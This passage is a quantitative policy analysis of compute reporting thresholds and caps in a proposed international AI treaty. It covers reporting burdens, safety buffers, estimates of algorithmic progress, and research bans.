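A wider gap adds smaller models to the reports, and these are the least useful for forecasting models at the cap. A forecast for a cap of 10^24 FLOP has to extend the trend by a factor of 100 if the largest reported run used 10^22 FLOP, but only by a factor of two if it used 5 × 10^23.

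### Safety buffers in company policies

AI companies have faced a similar problem in trying to detect a dangerous capability before a model fully has it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) committed the company to test for dangerous capabilities every time "effective compute" rose fourfold, and every three months. Effective compute is the amount a developer would have needed to reach the same performance without improved training methods. Anthropic aimed to design the tests to raise an alarm at a sixth of the effective compute at which it expected real danger.

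A model just short of the alarm level at one test could be at almost four times that level by the next, while the danger level is at six times. That leaves a factor of 1.5 in compute for the staff to finish their tests while training continues. If a single run on a steady cluster had taken 60 days to reach four times the alarm level, they would have another 30 days before it reached the danger level. If the alarm went off and the company did not have the necessary protections in place, it would pause the training.

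A treaty could use the same idea by limiting the size of each step. For example, it could forbid developers from using more than four times the compute of the largest run that inspectors had tested, and limit a developer's first declared run to four times the reporting threshold. With a cap 100 times the threshold, inspectors would test at least three models before a developer could train one at the cap. With a cap 10 times the threshold, they would test at least one. Drafters who wanted three tests with the narrower gap could reduce the maximum step from 4 to 1.8. Without a limit on step size, a developer could make its first declared run at the cap, even if the gap were wide.

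However, the factor of six is weak evidence for any particular treaty gap. Anthropic explained only that the buffer had to be larger than the interval between tests. It also measured both in effective compute, which also accounts for better algorithms, whereas a treaty limit counts raw FLOP. Heim and Koessler note that policies from OpenAI and Google also used effective compute, but they advise regulators against it because it has no standard measure and outsiders would struggle to check the result.

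Anthropic has also changed what triggers an assessment of its models. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) required a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, or after six months of improvements in fine-tuning and other ways of getting more out of a model. The company counted those improvements in calendar time because it had no good way to measure their effect. Under version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and a separate analysis if it releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. Neither trigger uses a fixed multiple of compute. Anthropic explains that AI is developing too fast for it to specify in advance which tests will show that a model has become dangerous.

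### Tracking the whole field

If models trained with 10^23 FLOP start to do what previously took 3 × 10^23, a cap of 10^24 will allow more capable models than the drafters intended. Inspectors who tested models between the reporting threshold and the cap would notice the improvement. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the inspectorate's director could then change the thresholds immediately if waiting would create a security risk, but the new thresholds would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved them.

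Widening the gap beyond a factor of ten still helps here. To track progress, inspectors would plot models' test scores against the logarithm of their training compute and watch how the line moved. A wider range of compute would let them measure the line's slope more accurately. If developers spread their runs evenly across the gap on that logarithmic scale, widening it from a factor of ten to a factor of 100 would halve the error in the slope. Achieving the same accuracy with the narrower gap would take four times as many models.

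But the inspectorate doesn't have to get those models from developers. If a run at the cap costs a million dollars, as MIRI estimates, one at 10^22 FLOP should cost about $10,000. The inspectorate could train ten such models a year for $100,000, using approved methods and data it had chosen. That would probably give a cleaner measurement than a mix of commercial models would, and nobody would have to file a report.

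The inspectorate's own models would not show other people's discoveries, and declared runs might not either, because anyone with a forbidden improvement has a strong reason to keep it out of a run that inspectors will check. Researchers can also try new methods on models too small to declare. Tests of declared models are more likely to detect improvements that the draft leaves legal, such as better prompting, which could make even an old model perform much better.

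Heim and Koessler consider whether ordinary regulation should set its threshold for scrutiny above, at or below the frontier. A threshold below the frontier gives what they call a "margin of safety", since nobody fully knows what even models below it can do. It is also the most likely of the three to catch models that turn out to be harmless, which creates work for companies and regulators. In 2024, they placed the frontier at 10^25 to 10^26 operations. The lowest range they considered was 10^24 to 10^25, and MIRI's entire reporting band is below it.

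## What a wide gap costs in reports

Each factor of ten added to the gap brings in smaller training runs, of which there are more, and somebody has to report and review every one. The yearly load is the number of declared runs (n) multiplied by the work each takes (w):

load = n × w

Widening the gap raises the number of reports. The treaty's drafters choose how much work each report requires, which can range from a few minutes of form-filling to weeks of inspection by two governments.

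### How many runs each threshold catches

The most widely used counts come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps databases of AI models. In mid-2025, it listed 33 models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that it thought were below that level but could not rule out. By then, developers had trained 50 to 100 models above 10^24 FLOP. In July, the technology news site The Stack reported that Epoch knew of at least 201 models above 10^23 FLOP and suspected another 126.

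Lowering the threshold from 10^25 to 10^23 FLOP raises the count of known models from 33 to 201, a factor of 6.1, or about 2.5 for each order of magnitude. Including the 126 possible models raises the latter factor to about 3.1. The rise is steeper in earlier figures from Kumar and Manning (2025), *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, which put the 2023 counts at 54 models above 10^23 FLOP, 19 above 10^24 and 4 above 10^25, a factor of 3.7 for each order of magnitude.

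The true figure is probably at the upper end of this range, because small models are easier to miss. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) bases its forecasts on "notable" models, meaning those that are highly cited, widely used, expensive, historically important or the best of their time. Of at least 324 models likely to be above 10^23 FLOP, only 156 were notable, and only 84 of those had a training compute estimate. Large models usually qualify as notable on release, but a small one may take years to gain enough citations or users.

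Unreleased models are missing too. Epoch's staff searched benchmarks, model repositories, press releases and non-English media for models above 10^23 FLOP, but Our World in Data's *Number of large-scale AI systems released per year* (2026) warns that they may have overlooked secretive developers. When a developer publishes no training details, Epoch estimates the model's compute from its test scores. In a check on models of known compute, those estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method would have put DeepSeek-V2, which took 10^24 FLOP, at 4.6 × 10^24.

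These are running totals, but an inspectorate needs to know how many reports will arrive each year. In April 2024, *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) listed 81 models known to be above 10^23 FLOP and another 86 suspected to be. Fifteen months later, the known total had risen by 120 and the combined total by 160, so the totals grew by roughly 96 to 128 models a year. Some of the additions may have been older models that Epoch had only just found.

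Suppose, then, that developers train 110 models a year above 10^23 FLOP, and that the count multiplies by k for each factor of ten. If F models a year would be above the cap, the number in the reporting band is:

n = F × (k^(log10 g) − 1)

The number of reports is F × (k − 1) with a gap ratio of 10 and F × (k² − 1) with a gap ratio of 100. Widening the gap from 10 to 100 therefore multiplies the number of reports by k + 1, which is 3.5 if k is 2.5 and 5 if k is 4. The table shows the yearly number of reports under a cap of 10^24 FLOP.

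| Gap ratio | Reporting threshold (FLOP) | k = 2.5 | k = 3 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 10 | 10^23 | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| 30 | 3.3 × 10^22 | 125 | 150 | 185 |
| 100 | 10^22 | 230 | 295 | 410 |
| 1,000 | 10^21 | 645 | 955 | 1,730 |

The figures for gaps above 10 are extrapolations, since Epoch's list of compute-intensive models includes no models below 10^23 FLOP. They are also likely to be too low, because Epoch counts models rather than training runs. Epoch's forecasts treat DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because DeepSeek made R1 by further training V3. A treaty would require a report for each stage that crossed the threshold, and for large runs that failed.

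Fine-tuning could add the most reports. The European Union excludes most fine-tuning from its system by treating someone who modifies a model as its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, that threshold is about 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP. MIRI's draft would require a report at 10^22 FLOP, about 33 times lower.

Under these assumptions, with k at 3, the cap would forbid about 37 models a year, and some of their developers would presumably train just below it instead. Those runs would have to be reported however wide the gap was, so they would add the same number of reports to every row.

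### How fast the numbers grow

Kumar and Manning forecast how many models will exceed various compute thresholds by the end of 2028. They project how much compute the industry will use for training each year, then divide it among models of different sizes, using the pattern in Epoch's records of past models. With 90% confidence, they expect 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP and 45 to 148 above 10^26. They also expect each year to add more models than the one before.

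Epoch's forecast instead starts by projecting the size of the largest training run from spending, chip performance and training time. It then estimates how many other models there will be and how much smaller their training runs will be. In the central scenario, the number of notable models above 10^26 FLOP rises from about 10 at the start of 2026 to 80 in 2028 and 235 in 2030. The 2030 figure is 61 if spending levels off after the data centres already under construction, and 528 if investment booms and spreads among many developers.

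Epoch's forecast does not account for the effect of regulation, so it does not apply to a world where MIRI's cap is in force. Both forecasts are more useful for a treaty with higher limits. With a reporting threshold of 10^25 FLOP and a cap of 10^26, the differences between Kumar and Manning's lower figures, and between their upper ones, suggest that developers would have trained very roughly 60 to 160 models between the two limits by the end of 2028. Since that total covers several years, a tenfold gap at this level would create a modest amount of work.

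The European Union's experience is consistent with the upward trend. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* reported in April 2026 that tens of models were likely to pass the 10^25 threshold within months. Experts and European governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so.

A frontier-relative threshold, set as a fraction of the largest training run to date, produces a much steadier workload. Kumar and Manning expect about 7 models a year within half an order of magnitude of the largest run, 15 within one order and 21 or 22 within one and a half. If the cap were at the frontier, these would be the numbers of reports a year for gaps of about 3, 10 and about 30. Each step adds about seven reports, whereas each step in the table above roughly doubles the number.

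Part of that difference may come from the missing small models, which would make the count level off too early. Epoch's figures for the top order of magnitude are also quite different. Historically, a typical year had only 3 notable models within a factor of ten of the largest, and Epoch's scenarios for 2030 range from 3 to 56. So a frontier-relative threshold probably keeps the number of reports in the tens, but nobody can say with much confidence where in that range it would fall.

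### The work in each report

In 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule to carry out President Biden's executive order on AI and estimated the burden of reporting. The proposal in the Federal Register (2024) covered training runs above 10^26 operations and very large computing clusters. Every quarter, a company would email the department a list of the runs it planned for the next six months. The department would then send questions about the training, the company's security, who held the model's parameters and how the model had performed in safety tests. The company would have 30 days to answer, and seven days to answer any follow-ups.

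The department expected all this to affect between zero and 15 companies and to take them 5,000 hours a year in total. With 15 companies, that is 333 hours each, or about two months of one person's time. The estimate covers a company's whole year, not a single run, but it gives an idea of how much work a detailed report involves.

At $100 an hour, 333 hours of paperwork costs about $33,000. That is 3% of the $1 million cost of a run at MIRI's cap, but more than three times the $10,000 cost of a run at 10^22 FLOP. Rahman and colleagues gave a higher price in 2024, hundreds of thousands of dollars or more for 10^23 FLOP. At that price, a run at 10^22 FLOP would cost tens of thousands of dollars, and the paperwork would still cost about as much as the training.

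The people affected would also be different. The Commerce Department described the companies above its threshold as well-resourced technology companies, but universities and nonprofits train models at around 10^22 FLOP. For example, a small team at the Singapore University of Technology and Design trained TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, on about 3 trillion tokens, using 16 chips for about three months. By the formula C ≈ 6 × P × D, that took about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. The nonprofit EleutherAI made the Pythia series so that researchers could study how language models learn, and its largest model also took about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Under MIRI's draft, both teams would have needed approval from American and Chinese inspectors.

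Open-source projects may find reporting particularly awkward. ITIF's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* (2024), from a Washington think tank that generally opposes heavy technology regulation, objected that the rule could burden these projects disproportionately because they don't fit the usual ideas of ownership and possession. This problem affected very few projects at a threshold of 10^26 operations, but it would affect many more at 10^22, where a loose group of volunteers might have nobody responsible for answering the questions.

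Inspection costs still more. If an American and a Chinese inspector each spent five working days on a run, at $1,000 a day each including travel, the inspection would cost $10,000. That would double the cost of a run at MIRI's reporting threshold but add only 1% to the cost of one at the cap. The extra cost might be lower in large data centres, because Scher and colleagues want inspectors to have continuing physical access to the chips anyway, to check what they are being used for. An inspector who is already in the building can review another run without another journey. The cost of stationing inspectors permanently depends on how many sites are monitored. The limit of 16 H100-equivalents determines that number, so moving the reporting threshold would hardly change the cost.

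Each report also has to be kept secure. The Commerce Department called the information it wanted "extremely sensitive", and MIRI's draft would require much more, including all the training code and data. An inspectorate that received 300 such reports a year would be a more attractive target for spies than one that received 75. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information.

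Even a light duty takes effort to enforce. The European Union requires providers to publish summaries of their training data, but *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, an August 2026 review by the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, found only one from a Chinese provider, MiniMax. An authority that lowers its reporting threshold has to enforce the duty against more developers, many of whom it will never have heard of.

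### Are the limits too low?

Some critics of MIRI's draft think its limits are far too strict. They point out that the largest training runs have already reached about 5 × 10^26 FLOP without causing a catastrophe. If 16 H100s each sustained 5 × 10^14 operations per second, they would need almost 2,000 years to match that. Even if better algorithms made training ten times as efficient, a limit of about 64 H100s would keep an unmonitored cluster 50 years away from today's frontier.

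MIRI responds that it calculates how long a small cluster would take to reach 10^24 FLOP, while the critics calculate how long it would take to match the training compute of the largest existing models. MIRI's target is 500 times lower, and the chips run twice as fast with 8-bit arithmetic, so the time falls to about two years.

MIRI starts so low partly because nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence needs, and partly because existing models may already be close to dangerous. When MIRI explained its thresholds, AI companies had begun to say they could not rule out their models giving novices substantial help with biological or chemical weapons, and OpenAI planned to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

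These are strong reasons for a low cap if one accepts MIRI's view of the danger, although MIRI admits that too low a limit would sacrifice a great deal of value. They are weaker reasons for a reporting threshold of 10^22 FLOP, which is meant to guard against illicit new training methods. If the research ban works, there should be few such methods, and if it fails badly, 10^22 FLOP may not be low enough.

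The number of reports depends on the limits themselves as well as the gap between them. If the critics persuaded negotiators to multiply both limits by 100, the gap would stay the same, but reporting would start at 10^24 FLOP, where there are far fewer runs and most developers could handle the paperwork. MIRI notes that 100,000 chips training a model with 10^26 FLOP are also much more noticeable than 1,000 chips training one with 10^24, but it gave this little weight when it chose its limits. If negotiators raised only the cap, the gap would grow to 10,000 and every small developer would still have to report, because the reporting threshold would not change.

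### Graduated duties

A treaty doesn't have to ask the same of every run in the band. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 requires factories to declare chemicals at one quantity and accept routine inspections at a larger one. The convention sorts chemicals into three schedules according to how dangerous they are and how much industry uses them, and its Verification Annex sets these yearly amounts for the second and third:

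| Chemicals | Declare above | Inspect above | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| BZ, an incapacitating agent (Schedule 2) | 1 kg | 10 kg | 10 |
| Other toxic chemicals in Schedule 2 | 100 kg | 1 tonne | 10 |
| Ingredients for weapons in Schedule 2 | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes | 10 |
| Schedule 3, which industry makes in bulk | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 6.7 |

Inspections also differ by schedule. At a Schedule 2 site, inspectors give 48 hours' notice and can stay for up to 96 hours. At a Schedule 3 site, they give 120 hours' notice and normally stay for no more than 24 hours. They choose Schedule 3 sites partly at random, and the annex limits how many inspections each country can receive in a year. Most of the chemical industry therefore does some paperwork, but inspectors visit far fewer factories.

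Schedule 1, which includes sarin and other chemical weapons, has a closer equivalent to a cap. A laboratory can make less than 100 grams a year for research or medicine without declaring it. Between 100 grams and 10 kilograms, it needs its government's approval, and inspectors can visit. It cannot make more than 10 kilograms, although each country may run one small facility with a higher limit. The laboratory's maximum is 100 times the amount at which declarations start, the same ratio as in MIRI's draft. That gap creates little work because few laboratories have any reason to make sarin, but it would create more in AI, where many people have a reason to train a small language model.

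For compute, the declaration line could be 10^22 FLOP and the inspection line 10^23, with the cap still at 10^24. With k at 3, the earlier table gives 295 reports a year, about 220 of them below the inspection line and 75 above it. If every run needed 333 hours of work, the total would be about 98,000 hours, or full-time work for around 55 people. If runs below the inspection line needed only a two-hour notification, the total would fall to about 25,400 hours. Widening the gap from 10 to 100 would then add less than 2% to the 25,000 hours needed under a treaty with a gap of 10 and full reports for every run.

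The notification could ask for the developer's name, the site, the number of chips, the planned FLOP and the start date. That would be enough for inspectors to see which developers were scaling up and to compare their declarations with records of chip use. It would not show whether a developer was using a forbidden training method, and detecting those methods is MIRI's main reason for watching runs this small.

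Random checks could recover some of that. Developers in the lower tier could keep their code, data and training logs for a few years, and inspectors could pick one run in 20 for a full review. These 11 reviews a year would add about 3,700 hours, bringing the total to around 29,000. A developer who used a forbidden method once would still have a 95% chance of escaping review, so a treaty that relied on these checks would need severe penalties. Even those might not deter a developer who expected a single run to produce something decisive.

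Inspecting after the fact also works less well for AI models than for chemical plants. An inspector who finds too much of a chemical can usually have it destroyed, but a developer may have copied a model and sent it abroad before the review begins. Random checks on small runs would therefore work better before training starts. The treaty could require developers to give a few days' notice of every declared run, so that inspectors can choose which ones to examine.

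## How better algorithms wear down a fixed gap

The same amount of training compute produces a more capable model each year, because researchers find better algorithms and developers prepare better training data. A treaty's reporting threshold and cap stay fixed, as does the ratio between them, but the models trained at each limit improve. Eventually a run too small to report can produce a model as capable as the ones the cap was meant to prevent.

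### How long a gap lasts

Let a be the efficiency gain, the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls each year. If a model takes C FLOP to train on the day the treaty starts, an equally capable one takes C/a^t after t years. A model that would once have needed the whole cap, K, comes within reach of an unreported run when K/a^t has fallen to R:

K / a^t = R

a^t = K / R = g

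t = ln g / ln a

A gap of 100× lasts 4.2 years if algorithms become 3× more efficient each year, 2.0 years at 10× and 1.1 years at 60×. A gap of 10× lasts half as long in each case, because ln 10 is half of ln 100.

The formula also gives the gap needed for a chosen lifetime, g = a^t. To last five years, the gap would have to be 243 if algorithms improve 3× a year, 100,000 at 10× and almost 800 million at 60×. With a cap of 10^24 FLOP, a gap of 100,000 would put the reporting threshold at 10^19 FLOP, which a single H100 can reach in under three hours. Drafters cannot make a fixed gap wide enough to last unless progress is slow.

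Better algorithms make the cap inadequate before they make the reporting threshold inadequate. By the time an unreported run can match what the cap originally allowed, a legal run just below the cap can match what once took g times the cap. In the MIRI draft, g times the cap is 10^26 FLOP, within a factor of five of the largest runs so far. If the drafters left a safety margin, so that models become dangerous only at m times the cap, declared runs reach that level after ln m / ln a years and unreported runs after ln(g × m) / ln a. With a margin m of 3, a gap g of 100 and an annual gain a of 10×, declared runs take about six months and unreported runs about two and a half years. During the two years between, dangerous runs fit under the cap, but developers still have to declare them. Inspectors under the MIRI draft could refuse to approve these runs. If a treaty required only notification,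 inspectors could not stop the runs until governments lowered the cap.

Limits on unmonitored chips weaken in the same way. Sixteen H100s need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. If algorithms improve 10× a year, the same chips could reach the same capability in 73 days after one year of progress, and in about a week after two. Scher and colleagues point out that the cluster size inspectors need to watch shrinks each year by the same factor as algorithms improve. At 3× a year, fewer than two chips could do the work of the original 16 after two years, and little more than half a chip could after three. They expect that ordinary consumer computers would eventually be enough, and they think monitoring those would be wrong even if it were possible.

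### Estimates of the yearly gain

The MIRI draft's figure of 3× a year comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. They analysed hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the pre-training compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. Over the whole period, that comes to a gain of about 22,000×.

This is a good summary of the history, but it covers only pre-training and ends before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The estimate also rests on the assumption that every company had equally good methods at any given time. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that this could badly distort the result, and that progress might have been as much as nine times slower than estimated. One of the study's authors accepts, in a 2026 review for Epoch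 AI's newsletter, that the objection is potentially devastating.

One difficulty is that the standard tests of AI models, called benchmarks, wear out. Early models score close to zero and later ones close to 100%, so no single test can track progress for long. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale, using models that had taken several of the tests to link them together. They then assumed that a model's capability, c, depends on its training compute, F, like this:

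c = k × ln F + b

Here k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the efficiency gain is:

a = e^(Δb / k)

They estimated Δb at 0.297 and k at 0.168, which gives a gain of about 6× a year. The weak point is k, which they estimated from just 12 models across three generations of Meta's Llama. Depending on the generation, k was between 0.12 and 0.20. Because k is in the exponent, the estimated gain ranges from 1× to 50×. When they estimated k from every model with known training compute, the gain fell to 2.7×, though they expect that method to understate progress.

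As a check, they also looked for models that matched an earlier model while using less compute. The median gain was about 10× a year, but the results ranged from 2× to 400×. They put this in an appendix and called the method "quite unreliable".

Aaron Scher, a co-author of the MIRI draft, applied much the same direct method to models from 2023 to 2025 in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each of a series of scores on an index of ten benchmarks, Scher fitted a line through the models that had reached that score with less compute than any before them. The compute needed to reach a given score fell by a median of 16× a year, or by about 60× in an average that Scher weighted by judgement. Scher forecast 20× for the following year, with an 80% chance of a figure between 2× and 200×.

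Each line passes through only a few models, and the slopes run from 2× to 30,000× a year. The steepest line starts with Grok 3, which xAI trained with an enormous amount of compute. About a week later, Anthropic released a model that scored in the same range but had probably been trained with far less. Scher acknowledges that nobody made algorithms ten times better in that week.

A critic suggested that Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model, both unusually inefficient, were responsible for the high figures. When Scher removed them, the average fell to 44× but the median stayed at 16×, and the critic withdrew the claim. Other objections remain. Developers may have tuned newer models to do well on the benchmarks, and some of the questions may have leaked into the training data. Reasoning models also do more computation each time somebody uses them, which the training total does not include.

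Even so, the critic agreed that 3× was too low for this kind of progress, and the two made similar forecasts of how much compute it would take, by the end of September 2026, to match a DeepSeek model that had taken 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP a year earlier. Scher expected 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, a gain of 20×, and the critic expected 3 × 10^23, a gain of 13×. That date has now passed, so anyone choosing a value for *a* could start by checking which forecast was closer.

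The review for Epoch AI estimates algorithmic progress at 10× a year, including post-training, with an 80% range of 2× to 50×. The author admits the figure might be different on another day. One comparison in the review suggests a gain of only 2× to 5× a year. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, took about as much compute to train as GPT-3, from 2020, but does much better on a broad test of knowledge.

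| Estimate | Gain per year | Range | A gap of 10 lasts | A gap of 100 lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (pre-training only) | 3× | 1.5× to 64× | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| Ho and colleagues, main method | 6× | 1× to 50× | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| Ho and colleagues, direct check | 10× | 2× to 400× | 1.0 year | 2.0 years |
| MIRI, median | 16× | – | 0.8 years | 1.7 years |
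| MIRI, forecast | 20× | 2× to 200× | 0.8 years | 1.5 years |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60× | – | 0.6 years | 1.1 years |
| Epoch AI, 2026 review | 10× | 2× to 50× | 1.0 year | 2.0 years |

These estimates share a lot of data, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The lifetime of a gap is less uncertain than a itself because it depends on the logarithm of a. The review's range for a, 2× to 50×, covers a factor of 25, but the lifetime of a gap of 100 varies only from 6.6 years to 1.2 years.

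### Catching up with the frontier

"Algorithmic progress" can mean two things. Catching up means using less compute to match what a larger run has already achieved. Progress at the frontier means getting more out of the largest runs, and so reaching capabilities no model has had before. Frontier progress is harder to measure because it involves estimating how an old method would have performed at a scale nobody tried.

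Catching up is often faster because developers know the goal is possible and can use the larger model to produce training data or act as a teacher. For example, DistilBERT, an early distilled model, was trained with 3% of the original model's compute and kept 97% of its capabilities.

A reporting threshold loses its effectiveness as small training runs match capabilities that larger runs have already reached. The cap loses its effectiveness the same way under MIRI's limits, because someone training a small model could use one of the larger models already free to download as a teacher. Ho and colleagues tried to exclude distilled models from their main estimate, while Scher included them, so Scher's higher figures are probably closer to what would happen under a treaty that did not count the teacher's compute.

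On the other hand, those figures come from a period when companies kept releasing larger models for others to learn from. A working cap would stop that. Developers could still learn from the old models, but once small models had caught up with them, further progress would have to come from new ideas. The rate for 2023 to 2025 may therefore be too high for the later years of a treaty. But if a cap were set above the frontier, progress at the frontier would determine how long that cap lasted, because nobody can copy a capability that does not exist yet.

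### Methods that help more at larger scale

So far, the formula has assumed that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in small and large runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training small models with old and new methods. They removed recent improvements one at a time and found that most reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The improvements also overlapped, so multiplying their separate gains predicted a total of 21.7×, while the actual total was 7.9×.

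They then compared the transformer, the design behind almost all of today's language models, with the LSTM, which it replaced after 2017. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed 7.9 times less compute to reach one level of error and 29 times less to reach a lower one. They extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a 2023 model, and estimated an early transformer's advantage at 352×. The other change that mattered more in large runs was a better split of compute between model size and data, which added 3.7×.

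In total, they could account for a 3,360× gain between 2012 and 2023, or 2.1× a year. Those two changes produced 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. For a run of 10^16 FLOP, the total gain may have been only about 20×.

If algorithmic progress depends on scale, the reporting threshold and the cap lose their effect at different rates. Suppose efficiency doubles each year for runs near the threshold and triples for runs near the cap. With a 100× gap, an unreported run would take 6.6 years to match the original cap, compared with 4.2 years if efficiency tripled each year for both. But by then, a run at the cap would be almost 1,500 times as efficient as when the treaty started. The threshold would therefore last longer than a single estimate based on large models suggests, while the cap would need revisiting much sooner.

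The real difference is probably smaller. If the total gain rises smoothly from 20× at 10^16 FLOP to 3,360× at 1.3 × 10^22, it grows by a factor of about 5.3 for every hundredfold increase in compute, or about 16% a year over 11 years. If runs at 10^22 FLOP improved by 2.1× a year, runs at 10^24 would improve by about 2.4×. That difference is small compared with the disagreement over a itself. A drafter who chose a gap of 100 could therefore reasonably treat both limits as wearing out at the same speed.

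For treaties, it matters more that some of the measured progress came from growth in compute. As runs got larger, they benefited more from the transformer, even in years when nobody improved it. The size of this effect depends on the starting point. Gundlach and colleagues find that the advantage of a mixture of experts, a modern kind of transformer, over LSTMs grows by 63% a year as runs get larger. They put its advantage over an ordinary transformer at a constant 2×. A treaty that started now would start from today's transformers, and its cap would stop runs from growing.

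*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, examines the consequences of an earlier version of these results. With compute fixed at 10^18 FLOP, efficiency doubled about every 13 months, compared with every 7 months when compute could grow. A gap of 100 would last about 7 years at the slower rate and about 4 at the faster one. Forethought concludes that a hard cap would work better than MIRI assumed, and that a research ban is less necessary. It also thinks such a ban would work less well if governments let training runs keep growing, because larger runs make good methods easier to spot.

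*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), an essay by a writer who claims no expertise in training language models, gives an even lower estimate: core algorithms, excluding the transformer, have improved by less than 10× since 2018, or about 30% a year. As a check, the essay considers nanochat, a small model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019 but cost 600 times less to train. It roughly divides that saving into 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from better algorithms, 2.5× from software that uses the chips more efficiently and 8× from better data. Only the algorithms and data reduce the FLOP needed, by a combined 40× in seven years, or 1.7× a year. At that rate, a gap of 100 would last almost nine years.

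Relying on these low figures would be risky. Gundlach and colleagues trained models with at most 29 million parameters and extrapolated to runs many thousands of times larger. They did not test better data, and their work stops at 2023, before reasoning models. According to the 2026 review for Epoch AI, models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than methods that need scale. Better data can also help small runs. Forethought suspects that the training behind reasoning models also works better at scale, but says there is no conclusive evidence.

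### Banning the research

MIRI accepts that limits on training runs are not enough, because better algorithms and hardware make a dangerous model easier to train over time. It proposes restricting research to slow algorithmic progress. Scher and colleagues call this controversial and normally a bad idea, but they see no other way to make a cap last.

They also worry about sudden advances. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of normal progress. A similar discovery would reduce a gap of 100 to an effective gap of 14 as soon as people began using it. If algorithms kept improving at 3× a year, the gap would then last another 2.4 years instead of 4.2, and inspectors might have no warning. A completely different approach to AI might need so little compute that neither limit would matter.

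The draft restricts work that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts work on training across scattered sites, better AI chips and better ways to make them. The inspectorate sorts restricted research into a controlled category, which governments must monitor, and a prohibited one. Research on specific uses such as medical diagnosis stays legal. Article VIII on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, is a broader version. It covers any improvement to frontier methods that makes AI more capable or more efficient, and any research into approaches other than machine learning.

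Inspectors would enforce the ban by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and placing auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because few people work at the frontier. They estimate that the top companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. But around 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions have some technical knowledge of AI. The ban would therefore be easier to enforce against the companies that make most of the progress today than against everyone who might contribute in future.

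The list of approved techniques adds a second check, but not for runs below the reporting threshold. Researchers can still learn from those runs which new methods are worth pursuing. Gundlach and colleagues could see the transformer's growing advantage in runs below 10^18 FLOP, at least 10,000 times smaller than MIRI's threshold of 10^22 FLOP. They warn, though, that a method that depends on scale can look unimpressive in a small test.

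Even an imperfect ban would be useful. If it stops a share q of progress, measured on a logarithmic scale, a gap lasts 1/(1 − q) times as long. Suppose algorithms would otherwise improve 10× a year. A ban that stopped half of this progress would reduce the gain to 3.2× a year, and a gap of 100× would last four years instead of two. If the ban stopped nine-tenths, the same gap would last 20 years. Widening the gap could not achieve this on its own, because without a ban the gap would have to be 10^20 to last that long.

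But once a better training method leaks, governments cannot make people forget it, whereas they can find and remove illegal chips. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, classes algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse. Barnett, who also worked on the MIRI draft, thinks that governments would need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. Military programmes are a particular problem because states that keep inspectors out of secret data centres may also keep them out of secret research programmes.

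AI systems that can do AI research would undermine the ban more seriously, because interviews and employment records would be of little use in detecting research done by a program. Barnett notes that a model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, so a cluster small enough to escape monitoring might be able to run it. Scher and colleagues wrote that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. Models have improved a great deal since then, so a treaty signed today would need a new assessment.

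If AI researchers tripled the pace of progress on a logarithmic scale, a 100-fold gap that would have lasted two years would last eight months. A shortage of compute might slow them down. The review for Epoch AI leans towards this view, because some of the best methods seem to prove useful only in large runs. In that case, the cap would also slow its own erosion somewhat, since nobody could legally test a new method at full scale. The review still treats rapid self-improvement as possible, and better training data might allow it without larger runs.

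### More computation at the time of use

A treaty that counts only training compute misses the compute a model uses after training. Reasoning models can improve their answers by using more compute on each question. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was equivalent to about 10 times more pre-training compute, although the models cost much more to run.

If extra computation at the time of use is worth a factor of s in training compute, a gap lasts:

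t = ln(g / s) / ln a

If s is 10 and the gain is 10× a year, a gap of 100 lasts one year instead of two. This applies only if the estimate of a excludes gains from reasoning. Scher's figures already include some of those gains, because the index scored reasoning models at their highest setting, so combining his figures with s would count them twice.

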